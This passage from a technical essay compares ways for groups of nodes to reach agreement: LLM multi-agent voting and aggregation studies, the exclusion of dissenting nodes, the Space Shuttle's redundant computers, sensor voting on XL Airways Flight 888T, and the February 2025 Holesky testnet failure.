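| Pooling, estimates only | 3.3 | 8.8 | 3.3 |
| Reconciliation, estimates with explanations | 68.3 | 41.7 | 38.3 |
| Reconciliation, estimates only | 0.8 | 15.8 | 0.4 |

Explanations accounted for nearly all of the difference. Adding a fixed sentence with no facts did not help, so the benefit evidently came from the information in the explanations and not just from the extra text.

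In the reconciliation task, 30% of the groups with explanations had an accurate median although their members still disagreed, and 15.4% of the groups without explanations agreed on a wrong answer. Results also depended heavily on the model. With explanations, Claude Sonnet groups were accurate and in agreement in all 40 runs, while groups of each of the three GPT-5.6 models achieved both in only two to five runs. Gao asked for low reasoning effort and used only eight scenarios per task, so this may not be a fair ranking of the models.

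The pooling task also exposes a weakness of convex validity, which requires the result to stay within the range of the starting values. For some roles, every private fact changed demand in the same direction. If each of four agents knows about a different new contract, the right answer is higher than all four first estimates, and convex validity would rule it out. The agents could reach it because they told each other their reasons.

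Groups of agents do not always act on a fact that only one member knows. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The shared facts favoured the wrong option, but facts known only to individual agents decisively favoured the right one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

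Anthropic also tested the opposite problem, in which an agent received reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could detect the lies only by noticing contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Making agents more trusting would help an agent that alone knows a true fact, but it would also help a liar. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so models can get better at telling such an agent from a liar, although its groups still chose wrongly about one time in seven.

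### Giving the rule more than votes

Some designs keep a fixed rule for combining answers but give it more information than a vote count. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, in which worker agents write answers separately and evaluator agents score them. Each evaluator gives every answer five scores, for qualities such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. The system combines the evaluators' scores using the geometric median and picks the answer with the highest combined score.

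On 100 exam questions, DecentLLMs chose the correct answer 71 times, compared with 64 for a two-thirds vote and 50 for a majority vote. However, Jo and Park did not run the two votes. They assumed that a leader would propose roughly the worst answer that could still pass, which puts voting at a disadvantage.

DecentLLMs assumes that most evaluators are honest and that honest evaluators can recognise a good answer. Jo and Park tested the first assumption on one question with eight honest evaluators. The system chose a correct answer with up to six Byzantine evaluators, but with seven it chose a Byzantine worker's answer, even though honest evaluators were still the majority.

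The second assumption held less well. On the same question, an honest worker's wrong answer received a combined score of 83.0 out of 100, higher than two of the five correct answers and close to the winning answer's 88.2. Two of the honest evaluators gave it full marks.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, use each agent's confidence in its own answer to reach agreement. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then picks the answer with the highest average confidence. The researchers measured confidence either by asking the model for a number or by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether its answer is right.

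In the test, six of the seven agents were "Byzantine", and all seven could communicate with each other. With the probe, the group answered all ten mathematics questions and all ten safety questions correctly, although only one in seven of the agents' first answers was right. With stated confidence instead, the group answered nine of the mathematics questions correctly but only three of the safety questions.

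Zheng and colleagues present this as exceeding the one-third bound, but their Byzantine agents were weaker models answering as well as they could. The bound concerns nodes that may do anything, including lie about their confidence. The researchers also chose the questions to separate the strong model from the weak one. Still, the experiment shows that a group can adopt a lone correct agent's answer if the others have a reliable sign that it is right. The probe provides such a sign, but only if someone trustworthy can read every model's activations.

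*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence-weighted voting among four strong agents, two weak ones and a lying adversary that always claimed complete confidence. When all seven were connected, the group answered 16.7% of commonsense questions and 43% of mathematics problems correctly. The paper's own method, Self-Anchored Consensus, reached 83.3% and 80%.

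With this method, each agent uses its own model to score the answers it receives and ignores what the senders claim about them. It discards up to *F* of the lowest-scoring answers, provided they score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. The agents do not all have to be connected to one another, but for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with *F* + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. This ensures that even if every agent ignores *F* neighbours, at least one agent's information can still reach all the others.

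Lee and colleagues prove that every answer an agent keeps has a score at least as high as the lowest score given to a reliable agent's answer. But the receiving model assigns these scores itself, so if it is prone to the same error as a faulty agent, it may keep the wrong answer and discard the right one. The method was also better at preventing harm than at spreading knowledge, since the agents' average accuracy rose by only 0.4 points on the mathematics problems and did not change on the commonsense questions.

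### Treating wrong answers as crashes

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) claim that simple voting can reduce errors to 3.4 per million steps, the "Six Sigma" standard from manufacturing. Their system breaks a job into small steps and gives each step to five cheap agents. A program called the Voting Judge groups answers that mean the same thing and picks one from the largest group. If the vote is too divided, the system adds agents, up to thirteen.

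Patel and colleagues treat a wrong answer as a crash fault because language models do not deliberately try to defeat the vote. This lets them use 2*f* + 1 agents instead of 3*f* + 1. But an agent with a wrong answer still votes, unlike a crashed node, which is silent. The smaller number is enough instead because the Voting Judge counts all the votes itself, so no agent can send different answers to different nodes, and *f* + 1 right answers outvote *f* wrong ones. The system must still keep the number of wrong answers to *f* or fewer.

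For that, the researchers rely on probability. If each of *n* agents is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, and *n* is odd, the probability that most of them are wrong is

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *pᵏ* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where *k* runs from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* agents out of *n*. With *p* = 5%, this gives 0.116% for five agents and about one in a million for thirteen. Patel and colleagues report 3.4 per million for thirteen, which is the Six Sigma target and not what the formula gives. Their appendix derives the figure from this formula, so it is a calculation and not a measured error rate.

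The result depends on the agents' errors being independent. For correlated errors, Patel and colleagues give the formula (1 − *ρ*)*P* + *ρp*, which amounts to assuming that, with probability *ρ*, the agents are either all correct or all wrong together. They put *ρ* at about 0.08 for agents from different model families. Adding agents does not reduce the second term, and with *p* = 5% that term alone is 0.4%, or 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the target.

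Because of an algebra mistake, the paper nevertheless concludes that the system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99. Solving the formula correctly for thirteen agents gives a limit of about 0.00005.

Adding agents when the vote is divided does not solve the problem either, because if five agents make the same mistake, their vote is not divided and no agents are added. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error that all the agents share.

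### Larger groups that split into camps

If agents see different evidence, a larger group has more evidence in total. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) tested whether larger groups also perform better. Each agent sees only a small part of a country's flag. The agents exchange guesses in pairs, with reasons in some versions, and try to name the country.

With GPT-4o agents, average accuracy was highest in groups of 16 and declined in larger groups. Larger groups agreed on the wrong country less often, but they split more often between the right country and a plausible rival. In one example with the French flag, a group of 4 had too little evidence, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru.

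Pavlova and Tanaka explain this using a model with three kinds of agent. Some see a part of the flag that points to the true country, some see a part that seems to point to the rival, and the rest cannot tell. Agents with clear evidence keep their answer, and the undecided ones copy the answers they receive.

Suppose 30% of agents see evidence for the true country and 5% see evidence for the rival. In a group of 4, there is a 24% chance that nobody has evidence for the truth, so the group may settle on a wrong answer by chance. In a group of 16, that chance falls to 0.3%, but there is a 44% chance that nobody has evidence for the rival. In a group of 64, both kinds of evidence are present 96% of the time. Neither side can convert the other's committed agents, so the split persists. To reproduce the fall in average accuracy as well, the model needs the further assumption that undecided agents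 accept one country more readily than the other.

The best group size is unlikely to be 16 in general. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how groups of agents settle on a shared word. According to an announcement from Flint's university, City St George's, the size at which a group's behaviour changes depends on the model and on what the agents are deciding. Pavlova and Tanaka also caution against drawing conclusions about deployed systems from their game. Tanaka's employer, NTT Research, nevertheless presents the findings as lessons for the workplace in its announcement, *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* (2026).

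Better evidence also has less effect in a large group. Giving one agent in eight a clear view of the German flag raised average accuracy by 40 points in groups of 8 but by only about 17 in groups of 128.

Pavlova and Tanaka argue that a split can be less dangerous than agreement on a false answer, even though it lowers average accuracy. Some agents in a split group still hold the right answer and can argue for it, but once every agent has settled on the wrong one, none is left to correct the others. By the usual guarantees of consistency and liveness, however, the split is the worse outcome. A group split between France, the right answer, and Peru has failed to agree, but it would meet both guarantees if every agent named Peru.

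## How a node that disagrees is shut out

A node that disagrees can correct the group only while the other nodes still take its messages into account. But some dissenting nodes may send false messages. Many systems therefore *isolate* nodes that look faulty by ignoring them, giving their votes less weight or removing them from the federation. The grounds for isolation range from cryptographic proof of a fault to being outvoted.

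### What each ground proves

If the trucking company's node equivocates by sending the manufacturer a signed "release" for entry 57 and the hospital a signed "hold", anyone who obtains both messages can prove it to the other nodes. *Oracular Byzantine Reliable Broadcast* (2022) points out that nobody can produce such a proof against an honest node, because an honest node never signs conflicting answers at the same step of a protocol. The proof requires signatures. The secret codes in the 2002 version of PBFT would not work as proof, because both nodes that share a key can compute the code, so the hospital could have invented the trucking company's message.

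*Accountable* protocols preserve this kind of evidence. One example is Polygraph, which Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli published in 2021. If equivocation splits the record, investigators can identify at least *f* + 1 culprits, even when as many as two thirds of the nodes are Byzantine, according to *Chasing the Speed of Light* (2023). The number comes from the overlap between quorums. With ten nodes and a threshold of seven, a quorum for "release" and a quorum for "hold" share at least four nodes, all of which signed both answers. (If the leader changed between the two votes, investigators need more of the log, because an honest node may sometimes vote again after such a change.)

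A node that signs two conflicting answers has broken the protocol, and the other nodes can exclude it without knowing why it signed both. An operator may have restored it from an old backup that had no record of its first vote, or a thief may have copied its key. The conflicting signatures also do not show which answer is true.

Silence is much weaker evidence. Unless the network has a known limit on delays, silence shows only that messages did not arrive, perhaps because of a slow connection or an attacker blocking them. A node also can't prove another node's silence to a third party. If the hospital reports that the warehouse never answered, the other nodes can't tell whether the warehouse stayed silent or the hospital is lying.

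Other nodes can draw a conclusion from an accusation if honest nodes accuse only Byzantine nodes. Every accusation then involves at least one Byzantine node: the accuser, the accused or both. *Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI* (2026) uses this to build proofs. Suppose up to two nodes are Byzantine, and a hospital's node has accused a warehouse's node. At most one Byzantine node remains outside that pair, so if two other nodes vote for the same answer, at least one of them is honest.

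Losing a vote shows only that a node disagreed. When the hospital's node sends "no" and the other three send "yes", the hospital may have a good thermometer while the others rely on a drifted logger, it may have a broken thermometer, or it may be lying to get a free replacement shipment. The messages are the same in all three cases, so nobody can tell them apart, even from a complete log of the vote. Earlier votes help only if someone later learned the right answers. McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, built a reliability model around this difference between agreement and correctness.

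### From an ignored vote to expulsion

The mildest form of isolation lasts for one decision. A PBFT node that loses the vote on entry 57 still has a full vote on entry 58. PBFT also replaces a leader that has been silent for too long, but the old leader remains a member and keeps its vote, so wrongly suspecting a leader does little harm.

After a node disagrees, reputation systems reduce the weight of its later votes. A node can also lose influence round after round without any accusation, as the hospitals did when the robust aggregation rules discounted their unusual updates.

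When a node is in *quarantine*, the other nodes still receive and record its messages but stop counting them. *Expulsion* removes the node from the membership list, which changes *n* and usually the quorum threshold.

*Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026) combines a temporary exclusion with a permanent one. If a client signs two different model updates for the same round, every node that has seen both leaves them out. The two signatures also form a proof, and any node that has this proof excludes the client from every round. All observers construct the same proof, so they do not need to vote on the client's guilt. Some blockchains, including Ethereum, also confiscate part of an offender's deposit.

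A node that returns must first catch up through a *state transfer*, in which it copies the current record from the others. It accepts a version only if at least *f* + 1 nodes confirm it, which ensures that at least one of them is honest. This repairs a damaged copy, but it also brings in the majority's mistakes. If the others expelled the hospital for its correct "no", the hospital would have to replace that entry with "yes" to rejoin.

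A federation may also put the node on probation and compare its votes with everyone else's before counting them again. A hospital with the only working thermometer would fail this check for as long as it reported the thermometer's readings accurately. Discovering that the hospital was right requires evidence other than the votes, such as a test of both the thermometer and the logger against a calibrated instrument.

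### The Space Shuttle's computers

*Computers in Spaceflight* (Tomayko, 1988), a history written for NASA, records that the Space Shuttle carried five identical IBM computers. *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers* (Sklaroff, 1976) describes how the design dealt with a failed one. During launch, reentry and landing, four of the computers ran the same program. All four received sensor data over shared lines, so they worked from identical inputs and should have produced identical commands. Disagreement was therefore good evidence of a fault, unlike disagreement among hospitals that hold different data.

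In each cycle, every computer added up its critical commands and sent the total to the others, which compared it with their own. A separate test checked for missing messages. Special circuits combined the computers' assessments of one another. Because a failed computer might not report itself, the healthy ones could force it to signal its failure to the crew.

The crew decided whether a computer flagged in this way would shut off its own output automatically. They could take some time because each control surface had an actuator with four channels, driven by different computers, and the actuator bypassed any channel that pushed against the others for too long. When only two channels remained, the actuator bypassed neither, and they could push against each other until somebody reset one.

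When only two computers are left, comparing them can show that one is wrong but not which one. Sklaroff calculated that running two without ever removing a failed one would cause 5.5 times as many losses of the whole set as arbitrarily shutting one down. A second computer helped only if other tests could identify the failed one more than half the time. An older NASA design document gives similar advice for three voting modules. After one fails, also switching off one of the two good modules can make the system more reliable, because a pair is more likely than a single module to suffer the next failure. This loses no information because the remaining module has the same data, but shutting out a hospital with the only thermometer would lose its readings.

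Many computer failures were temporary, so the design also had to allow for readmission. If permanent failures were half as common as temporary ones, never restoring a computer would lead to 16 times as many losses of the set as restoring computers continually, or 60 times as many if they were a quarter as common. Restoring computers only during quiet periods in orbit would reduce these ratios to 1.6 and 2.8. Sklaroff therefore left restoration to the crew, who could reload the program in orbit, and avoided the complication of readmitting a computer during a landing.

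None of these comparisons could expose a mistake in the program that all four computers ran. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* gives this as one of the reasons for adding the backup software. Chevers writes in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes* that a review panel had concluded that flying without a backup was an unnecessary risk.

### What wrongful expulsion costs

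A network of seven nodes with a quorum of five can tolerate two Byzantine nodes. Suppose two hospitals correctly report that a shipment got warm, while three other honest nodes rely on the temperature logger and report that it stayed cold. The two Byzantine nodes vote with the three. Together they have five votes, which is enough to expel the hospitals if the rules treat dissent as a fault.

Five nodes remain, and two of them are Byzantine. Tolerating two Byzantine nodes requires at least seven nodes in total, so the guarantee no longer holds, whatever the quorum size. With a quorum of four, the usual number for five nodes, the three honest nodes can no longer decide alone, so the Byzantine pair can block every decision by staying silent. With a quorum of three, the honest nodes can decide alone, but the pair can back "release" with one of them and "hold" with another, leaving honest nodes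 with conflicting decisions on record.

Expelling a Byzantine node has the opposite effect, because it reduces both *n* and the number of faults. For a federation that starts with exactly 3*f* + 1 nodes, the condition still holds afterwards as long as

wrongful expulsions ≤ 2 × rightful expulsions.

If the seven nodes expel one Byzantine node and two honest ones, for instance, the remaining four include one Byzantine node, which is still within the limit. The federation could even remove both nodes whenever one accuses another, provided that honest nodes never accuse each other. Each removed pair would then include at least one Byzantine node, so wrongful expulsions could not outnumber rightful ones. But if dissent counted as grounds for accusation, honest nodes would accuse each other, because those that trust the logger would accuse the hospitals.

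Reputation scores can do similar damage without expelling anyone. In an example from *Towards an axiomatic approach to truth discovery*, two sources contradict each other on a question that nobody else has answered. On a second question, one of them agrees with two further sources, and the other disagrees with all three. The scoring method therefore rates the dissenter as less trustworthy and rejects its answer to the first question. This is sensible if sources make mistakes independently, but it backfires if the majority shares a mistake.

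Suppose all seven nodes are now honest. Each starts with a weight of 1 and loses half its current weight whenever it loses a weighted majority vote. The two hospitals with thermometers correctly vote "no" on two warm shipments, but the five nodes that rely on the logger outvote them both times, so each hospital's weight falls to 0.25.

The next question is whether a crate arrived with a broken seal. The hospitals and two other nodes correctly vote "yes", and three nodes vote "no". An unweighted count would favor the right answer four to three, but the weighted count is 2.5 to 3 against it. The system records another wrong answer and halves the weights of all four nodes that were right. The other three now hold 3 of the total weight of 4.25, or 71%, and could settle every later entry alone even if the rules required two thirds of the weight.

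### Flight 888T

XL Airways Germany Flight 888T, an Airbus A320, crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan on 27 November 2008, killing all seven people on board. The airline was about to return the leased aircraft to Air New Zealand, and the pilots were checking its systems. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report, *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage*, in 2010.

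An A320 has three sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. The flight computers normally prevent this, and one item on the pilots' list was to slow down until that protection took over.

Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the aircraft without covering the sensors, and water had got into at least two of them. The water froze at cruising altitude, and two sensors stuck at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, according to extracts from the BEA's report reproduced by the aviation writer James Albright. Both readings were normal for cruising flight, and because the sensors stopped almost together at nearly the same value, the monitoring system did not warn the crew.

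A voting mechanism rejected any source that differed from the other two, and pilots could not see the vote, according to a passage of the report that a pilot posted in the forum thread *Airbus crash/training flight*. Germany's accident investigators, the BFU (2015), explain that the flight computers on the closely related A321 compare each of three readings with their average and reject one that is too far from it. Suppose two sensors are stuck at 4 degrees and the third correctly measures 10. The average is 6, so the correct reading is 4 degrees from it, while the stuck ones are only 2 degrees from it. The correct reading would therefore be the first to exceed the limit, whatever the limit is.

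Because the working sensor had been outvoted, the protection could not trigger. The computers also used the stuck readings to calculate the speed limits on the pilots' displays, so those limits were too low. One independent check did detect the problem. The computers compared two estimates of the aircraft's weight, one based on the angle of attack and the other on the fuel used, and a message reported the mismatch, but the crew did not notice it.

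The pilots were not trained for such checks. They had planned this one for about 14,000 feet, but improvised it at about 3,000 feet after an air traffic controller disrupted their programme by refusing their request for test manoeuvres. They slowed below the programme's minimum speed of 107 knots and kept waiting for the protection to activate. The stall warning sounded at 99 knots. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), by two of the BEA's investigators, explains that the warning came from the third sensor. The computers had excluded that sensor from the vote but not from the warning system.

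The captain increased thrust and pushed the nose down. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the aircraft's rolling and pitching made its airspeed readings diverge, which the flight control system treated as a failure of all three air data computers. It then switched to a basic mode without automatic trim. The horizontal stabiliser was still in its full nose-up position, and nobody turned the wheel that would have moved it. The nose rose to 57 degrees and the crew lost control. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first stall warning.

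The BEA attributed the accident to a loss of control after an improvised demonstration, while blocked sensors prevented the protections from working. It lists the low altitude, the handling of pitch and thrust, rinsing the aircraft without protecting its sensors, and the lack of rules for such flights among the contributing factors, but not the voting mechanism. That omission seems fair, since the same mechanism works well when a single sensor freezes. Still, the mechanism contributed by discarding the only correct reading, without telling the crew, just as they were relying on the protection to save them. They would have had a much better chance of surviving at 14,000 feet, or if they had been watching the minimum speed.

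The same fault recurred on 5 November 2014, on an A321 carrying 109 people from Bilbao. Two sensors froze at about 4.5 degrees during the climb. The protection's limit falls as an aircraft speeds up, and when the limit dropped below the stuck readings, the computers pushed the nose down although the wing was not about to stall. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was working, and the fault message also named that sensor.

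The pilots had to pull back on the stick continuously to stay level. They exchanged messages with technicians on the ground, who first suggested switching off the third sensor's data unit if necessary, but this made no difference. The technicians then looked at the readings and suspected that the other two sensors had frozen. The crew switched off one of those two sensors' data units, which disabled the protection, and the aircraft flew normally again 54 minutes after the computers had rejected the working sensor. The manufacturer later told crews who met the same problem to switch off two of the three units.

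### Isolating first and reviewing afterwards

Fifty-four minutes is also a reason to isolate faulty nodes quickly. If every rejection had to wait for technicians, a frozen sensor could interfere with the controls for an hour, whereas automatic voting removes it in seconds. Likewise, a faulty client in federated learning can spoil the model in every round while it is under review, and a node that equivocates can keep sending conflicting messages that may split the record. Two conflicting signatures from the same node justify excluding it immediately, because no explanation found in a review would make them compatible.

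When a node has only been silent or disagreed, a federation can quarantine it quickly rather than expel it permanently. If the seven nodes had quarantined the two hospitals instead of expelling them, the quorum would have stayed at five, and all five remaining nodes would have had to agree on every entry. The two Byzantine nodes could then have halted the record but not split it, and the hospitals' temperature readings would still have been in the log for investigators to find. A halt is acceptable for a shipping record, which can wait for an investigation. Aircraft designers have to give the crew a safe way to fly without the disputed readings, because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air.

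## A test network whose majority accepted an invalid record

In February 2025, most of the voting members of Holesky, a public test network for the Ethereum blockchain, accepted a block of transactions that broke Ethereum's written rules. The minority that rejected it was right, as the working sensor on Flight 888T had been. The network took two weeks to start settling entries again.

### How Ethereum settles its record

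The voting members are called *validators*. Anyone can become one on the main network by paying 32 ETH, Ethereum's currency, into a program on the ledger called the *deposit contract*. The system is stake-weighted, meaning votes count in proportion to these deposits. Test networks run the same software with currency that has no value.

A validator's computer runs two programs. The *execution client* carries out transactions and checks that each new block obeys the rules. The *consensus client* handles the voting and chooses which chain of blocks to follow. Separate teams write competing versions of both, so an error in one should affect only the validators that use it. The execution clients discussed here are Geth, Nethermind, Besu, Erigon and Reth.

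One validator may propose a block in each 12-second slot, and 32 slots make an *epoch* of 6.4 minutes. Each epoch has a *checkpoint*, and every validator votes once per epoch. The vote names a *target*, which is the current epoch's checkpoint, and a *source*, which is the latest justified checkpoint the validator knows of. A checkpoint becomes *justified* when validators with two thirds of the stake have voted for it as the target. It normally becomes *finalised* when validators justify the next checkpoint with this one as their source. The two rounds serve the same purpose as prepare and commit in PBFT. Two conflicting checkpoints can both become finalised only if validators with at least a third of the stake have broken a voting rule.

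Ethereum punishes such violations by *slashing*, which takes part of the validator's deposit and expels the validator. A validator may not cast two different votes for the same target epoch, or a vote that *surrounds* another of its votes by having an earlier source and a later target. For example, a vote from epoch 7 to epoch 12 surrounds one from epoch 10 to epoch 11. Validators usually run *slashing protection*, software that logs past votes and will not sign a new vote that conflicts with them.

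Validators that do not vote face a separate penalty, the *inactivity leak*, which begins to drain their deposits if more than four epochs pass without finality. The penalties grow with the square of the time, as Seri-Levi explains in *The Pectra Holesky Incident*, an account by the team behind the Lighthouse consensus client. A validator that never votes loses its place after 4,986 epochs, or about three weeks, according to *Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology*, a proposal written after the incident. As the absent stake shrinks, the voting validators' share of the total grows until it reaches two thirds and they can finalise again.

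A short leak costs validators little. The main network's first leak came in 2023, when it failed to finalise for nine epochs, and penalties totalled about 28 ETH, according to Blockworks' *Ethereum Devs Issue Final Report on Finality SNAFU*. A long leak is dangerous because it gives up consistency for liveness. If the network splits in two for weeks, each side can drain the balances of the other side's validators in its own copy of the record, then finalise a different history.

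### The missing address

The Pectra upgrade moved the job of detecting new deposits from consensus clients to execution clients. Execution clients therefore needed the deposit contract's address, which differs between networks. ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses*, which summarises the Besu team's post-mortem, reports that the specification gave only the main network's address and that nobody had a way to compare settings across clients. Besu defaulted to the main network's address. Geth had no address set for Holesky, according to its developers in the Ethereum Foundation's *Pectra Testnets Incidents Reports*. Nethermind's setting was also wrong. The three teams had written their clients separately but worked from the same incomplete specification.

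Earlier tests could not have exposed the error. Small development networks had the right address filled in from the start, and copies of the main network used the main network's address, which was correct there (EtherWorld, *Holesky Testnet Incident Postmortem Report*).

Pectra took effect on Holesky on 24 February 2025 at 21:55 UTC. Six minutes later, a validator proposed a block that contained a deposit. A client with the wrong address did not recognise the deposit, so the block came with an empty list of deposits. Erigon and Reth detected the omission and rejected the block. Geth, Nethermind and Besu accepted it, and the chain split.

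Developers found the cause within an hour, but validators voted for the wrong chain nearly as quickly. The *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective*, by ChainSafe, which develops another consensus client, records that 65% of the stake was voting for the wrong chain at 22:44. ChainSafe ran about 6% of the stake, and an unrelated bug had taken much of that offline. ChainSafe thinks this may have helped to prevent finality. When it fixed the bug and brought its validators back, they voted for the wrong chain because they all used Geth.

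By the time ChainSafe realised this, the wrong chain had a justified checkpoint with 71% of the stake behind it. Michael Sproul of the Lighthouse team had already shut down his team's validators, and ChainSafe shut down its own at 23:24. The wrong chain never became final, at least partly because operators who had learned of the mistake stopped voting.

According to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* (2025), Tim Beiko of the Ethereum Foundation told other developers that only about 10% of the stake was on the valid chain three days later. EtherWorld, reporting on the same call, put nearly 90% of validators on the wrong chain. That figure probably includes offline validators, since the highest share of actual votes that ChainSafe gives is 71%.

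Far more than a third of the nodes had departed from the rules, so the protocol's guarantees no longer applied. Nobody had lied or tried to attack the network. Every node applied an external validity test to each block, but most copies of the test contained the same error.

### Why the majority could not simply switch

Suppose the two chains share a justified checkpoint from epoch 7, and validators on the wrong chain have since justified epoch 10. One of them votes from source 10 to target 11. Its operator then installs corrected software and wants to vote on the right chain, where the latest justified checkpoint is still 7. A vote from 7 to 11 would be a second vote for epoch 11. A vote from 7 to 12, or to any later epoch, would surround the vote from 10 to 11. The network would slash the validator for either vote.

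The validator can vote on the right chain without penalty once that chain justifies epoch 10 or a later one. But justification takes two thirds of the stake, and most of the stake belonged to validators in the same position. Validators that had stopped before casting a vote with the wrong checkpoint as its source could switch to the right chain without penalty.

The rule can't make an exception for honest corrections, because a validator correcting a mistake signs the same pair of votes as one trying to get two histories finalised. Slashing protection therefore kept repaired validators from voting. They could still propose blocks, though many were offline or unable to find the correct chain. At first that chain had only 4 to 8 blocks per epoch out of a possible 32, according to the *Holesky Incident Debrief Notes*.

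Restarting a node with corrected software often put it back on the wrong chain. A consensus client that is catching up follows the chain with the most votes without first checking the transactions, and once it has seen a justified checkpoint it ignores any block that does not descend from it. Lighthouse nodes got stuck this way. The developers of Prysm, another consensus client, reported that their code treated a long run of empty slots as a sign of a dead-end fork, but the right chain had runs of more than 2,000 empty slots.

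The leak also could not distinguish the two sides, because it measures participation and each chain keeps its own count. On the wrong chain, a validator that voted only for the right one counted as absent, and its penalties would have been permanent if the wrong chain had won. Even on the right chain, so few validators were proposing blocks that a correct vote could go unrecorded for a long time, and the leak could then penalise a validator that did everything properly. Some Lighthouse nodes that normally used about 60 GB of disk space also needed more than 1 TB, and the team expected operators with modest hardware to drop out.

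### The repair

Developers determined which chain was right by checking the deposit address rather than by counting votes. They then had to get the software to accept that chain. The Lighthouse and Lodestar teams added an option that let an operator reject a particular block and everything built on it. People shared lists of nodes known to be on the right chain, and one trusted operator supplied a recent copy of the chain's state so that others did not have to rebuild it.

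All of this took place outside the protocol and required trust in whoever chose the block to reject. ChainSafe acknowledges that someone could misuse the option to split a node off from the network. EtherWorld raises a similar concern about letting operators choose their own starting checkpoint, since someone could persuade them to use a false one.

On 27 February the developers agreed that operators would switch off slashing protection at a set time and vote for the right chain, accepting the penalty, in the hope of finalising one checkpoint quickly. Saulius Grigaitis, who works on the Grandine client, objected that this needed too much coordination. That afternoon EthStaker, a community group, was still telling operators not to remove the protection, but a day later it told them to do so.

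The plan failed, and Holesky had still not finalised on 6 March, when a developer estimated that it would finalise on 28 March (Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Consensus Call #152 Writeup* (2025)). The network was slashing only one or two validators per block, as the Lodestar team reported in *Client testing call #27, March 3rd, 2025* (2025). Meanwhile, more operators got their validators working on the right chain, and the leak kept reducing the stake of absent validators. Finality returned on 10 March at about 19:00 UTC, according to CoinDesk's *Ethereum’s Holesky Hits Finality After 2 Weeks as Pectra Testing Continues* (2025).

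By then roughly a million validators were waiting to leave, and the network released at most eight per epoch. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #207 Writeup* (2025) puts the wait at about a year and a half, which matches those figures, while Beiko's *Holesky and Hoodi Testnet Updates* (2025) puts it at approximately one year. Nobody could test a validator's full life cycle with a queue that long, so the developers launched a replacement network, Hoodi, and the Ethereum Foundation (2025) announced Holesky's retirement that September.

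Holesky was open to anyone, which made its operators hard to reach. Sepolia, a second test network, had a less severe fault after its own Pectra upgrade in March. Its validators were a closed group, and Nixo (2025) writes in *Checkpoint* that this is why they coordinated a fix much faster. A federation of four companies that know one another would presumably be more like Sepolia.

The same repair probably would not work where the deposits are worth money. One developer on the 27 February call argued that main-network validators would never agree to slash most of the stake, and that users would declare the chain dead before it had gone three weeks without finality. Validators facing such losses would also have a strong reason to argue for keeping the invalid block and changing the rule to allow it.

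### Abstaining when the programs disagree

*Majority Fork Protection* proposes a way to keep validators out of the trap. It relies on *distributed validators*, each run jointly by several operators. With four operators, for instance, each holds a share of the signing key, and a vote needs three of the four shares. In the simplest version, one operator proposes a vote and the others check only that it would not lead to slashing, so operators on the right chain may help sign a vote for the wrong one.

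Under the proposal, each operator also compares the source and target epochs in the vote with its own, and signs only if they match. When the chains first split, these numbers are the same on both, so the operators may still help justify the wrong checkpoint. After that, the source epochs differ and operators on different chains refuse each other's votes. If no three agree, the validator abstains, just before the vote that would have trapped it. The operators don't compare the full ledger state because blocks reach them at slightly different times, so they would rarely agree.

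If a share *d* of the stake belongs to distributed validators that abstain, and a share *w* of the rest follows the wrong chain, that chain gets (1 − *d*)*w* of the vote. In the proposal's main example, *d* is 30% and *w* is 90%, so the wrong chain gets 63%, the right chain gets 7%, and neither can finalise. If *d* is 14%, the proposal's figure for the share when it was written, and *w* is 80%, the wrong chain gets 69% and finalises. If *d* exceeds a third, the wrong chain cannot finalise for any *w*.

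The calculation assumes that every distributed validator has operators who disagree. On Holesky, a group of four operators could each have run a different client (Geth, Nethermind, Besu and Reth), yet three of them would have been wrong, and three are enough to sign. Five such groups of four can be formed from the five clients, and two of them include all three faulty ones. According to its own text, the proposal gives no protection when the operators' clients share the bug, or when enough operators in a group prefer the wrong chain because it pays them more.

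It also claims that with 40% distributed validators, Holesky would not have needed its long leak, but this doesn't follow. The wrong chain on Holesky did not finalise either, and the leak started because nothing did. Abstaining validators would have had the real advantage of being free to join the right chain as soon as people had identified it. But 40% plus a tenth of the remaining 60% is only 46%. If everyone else was trapped, the leak would still have had to drain more than half of their stake before the right chain reached two thirds.

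Abstention can also hurt a group when the majority is right. Two operators with a buggy client can stop a group of four from voting, and the group then pays inactivity penalties if the network is not finalising.

### Client diversity on the main network

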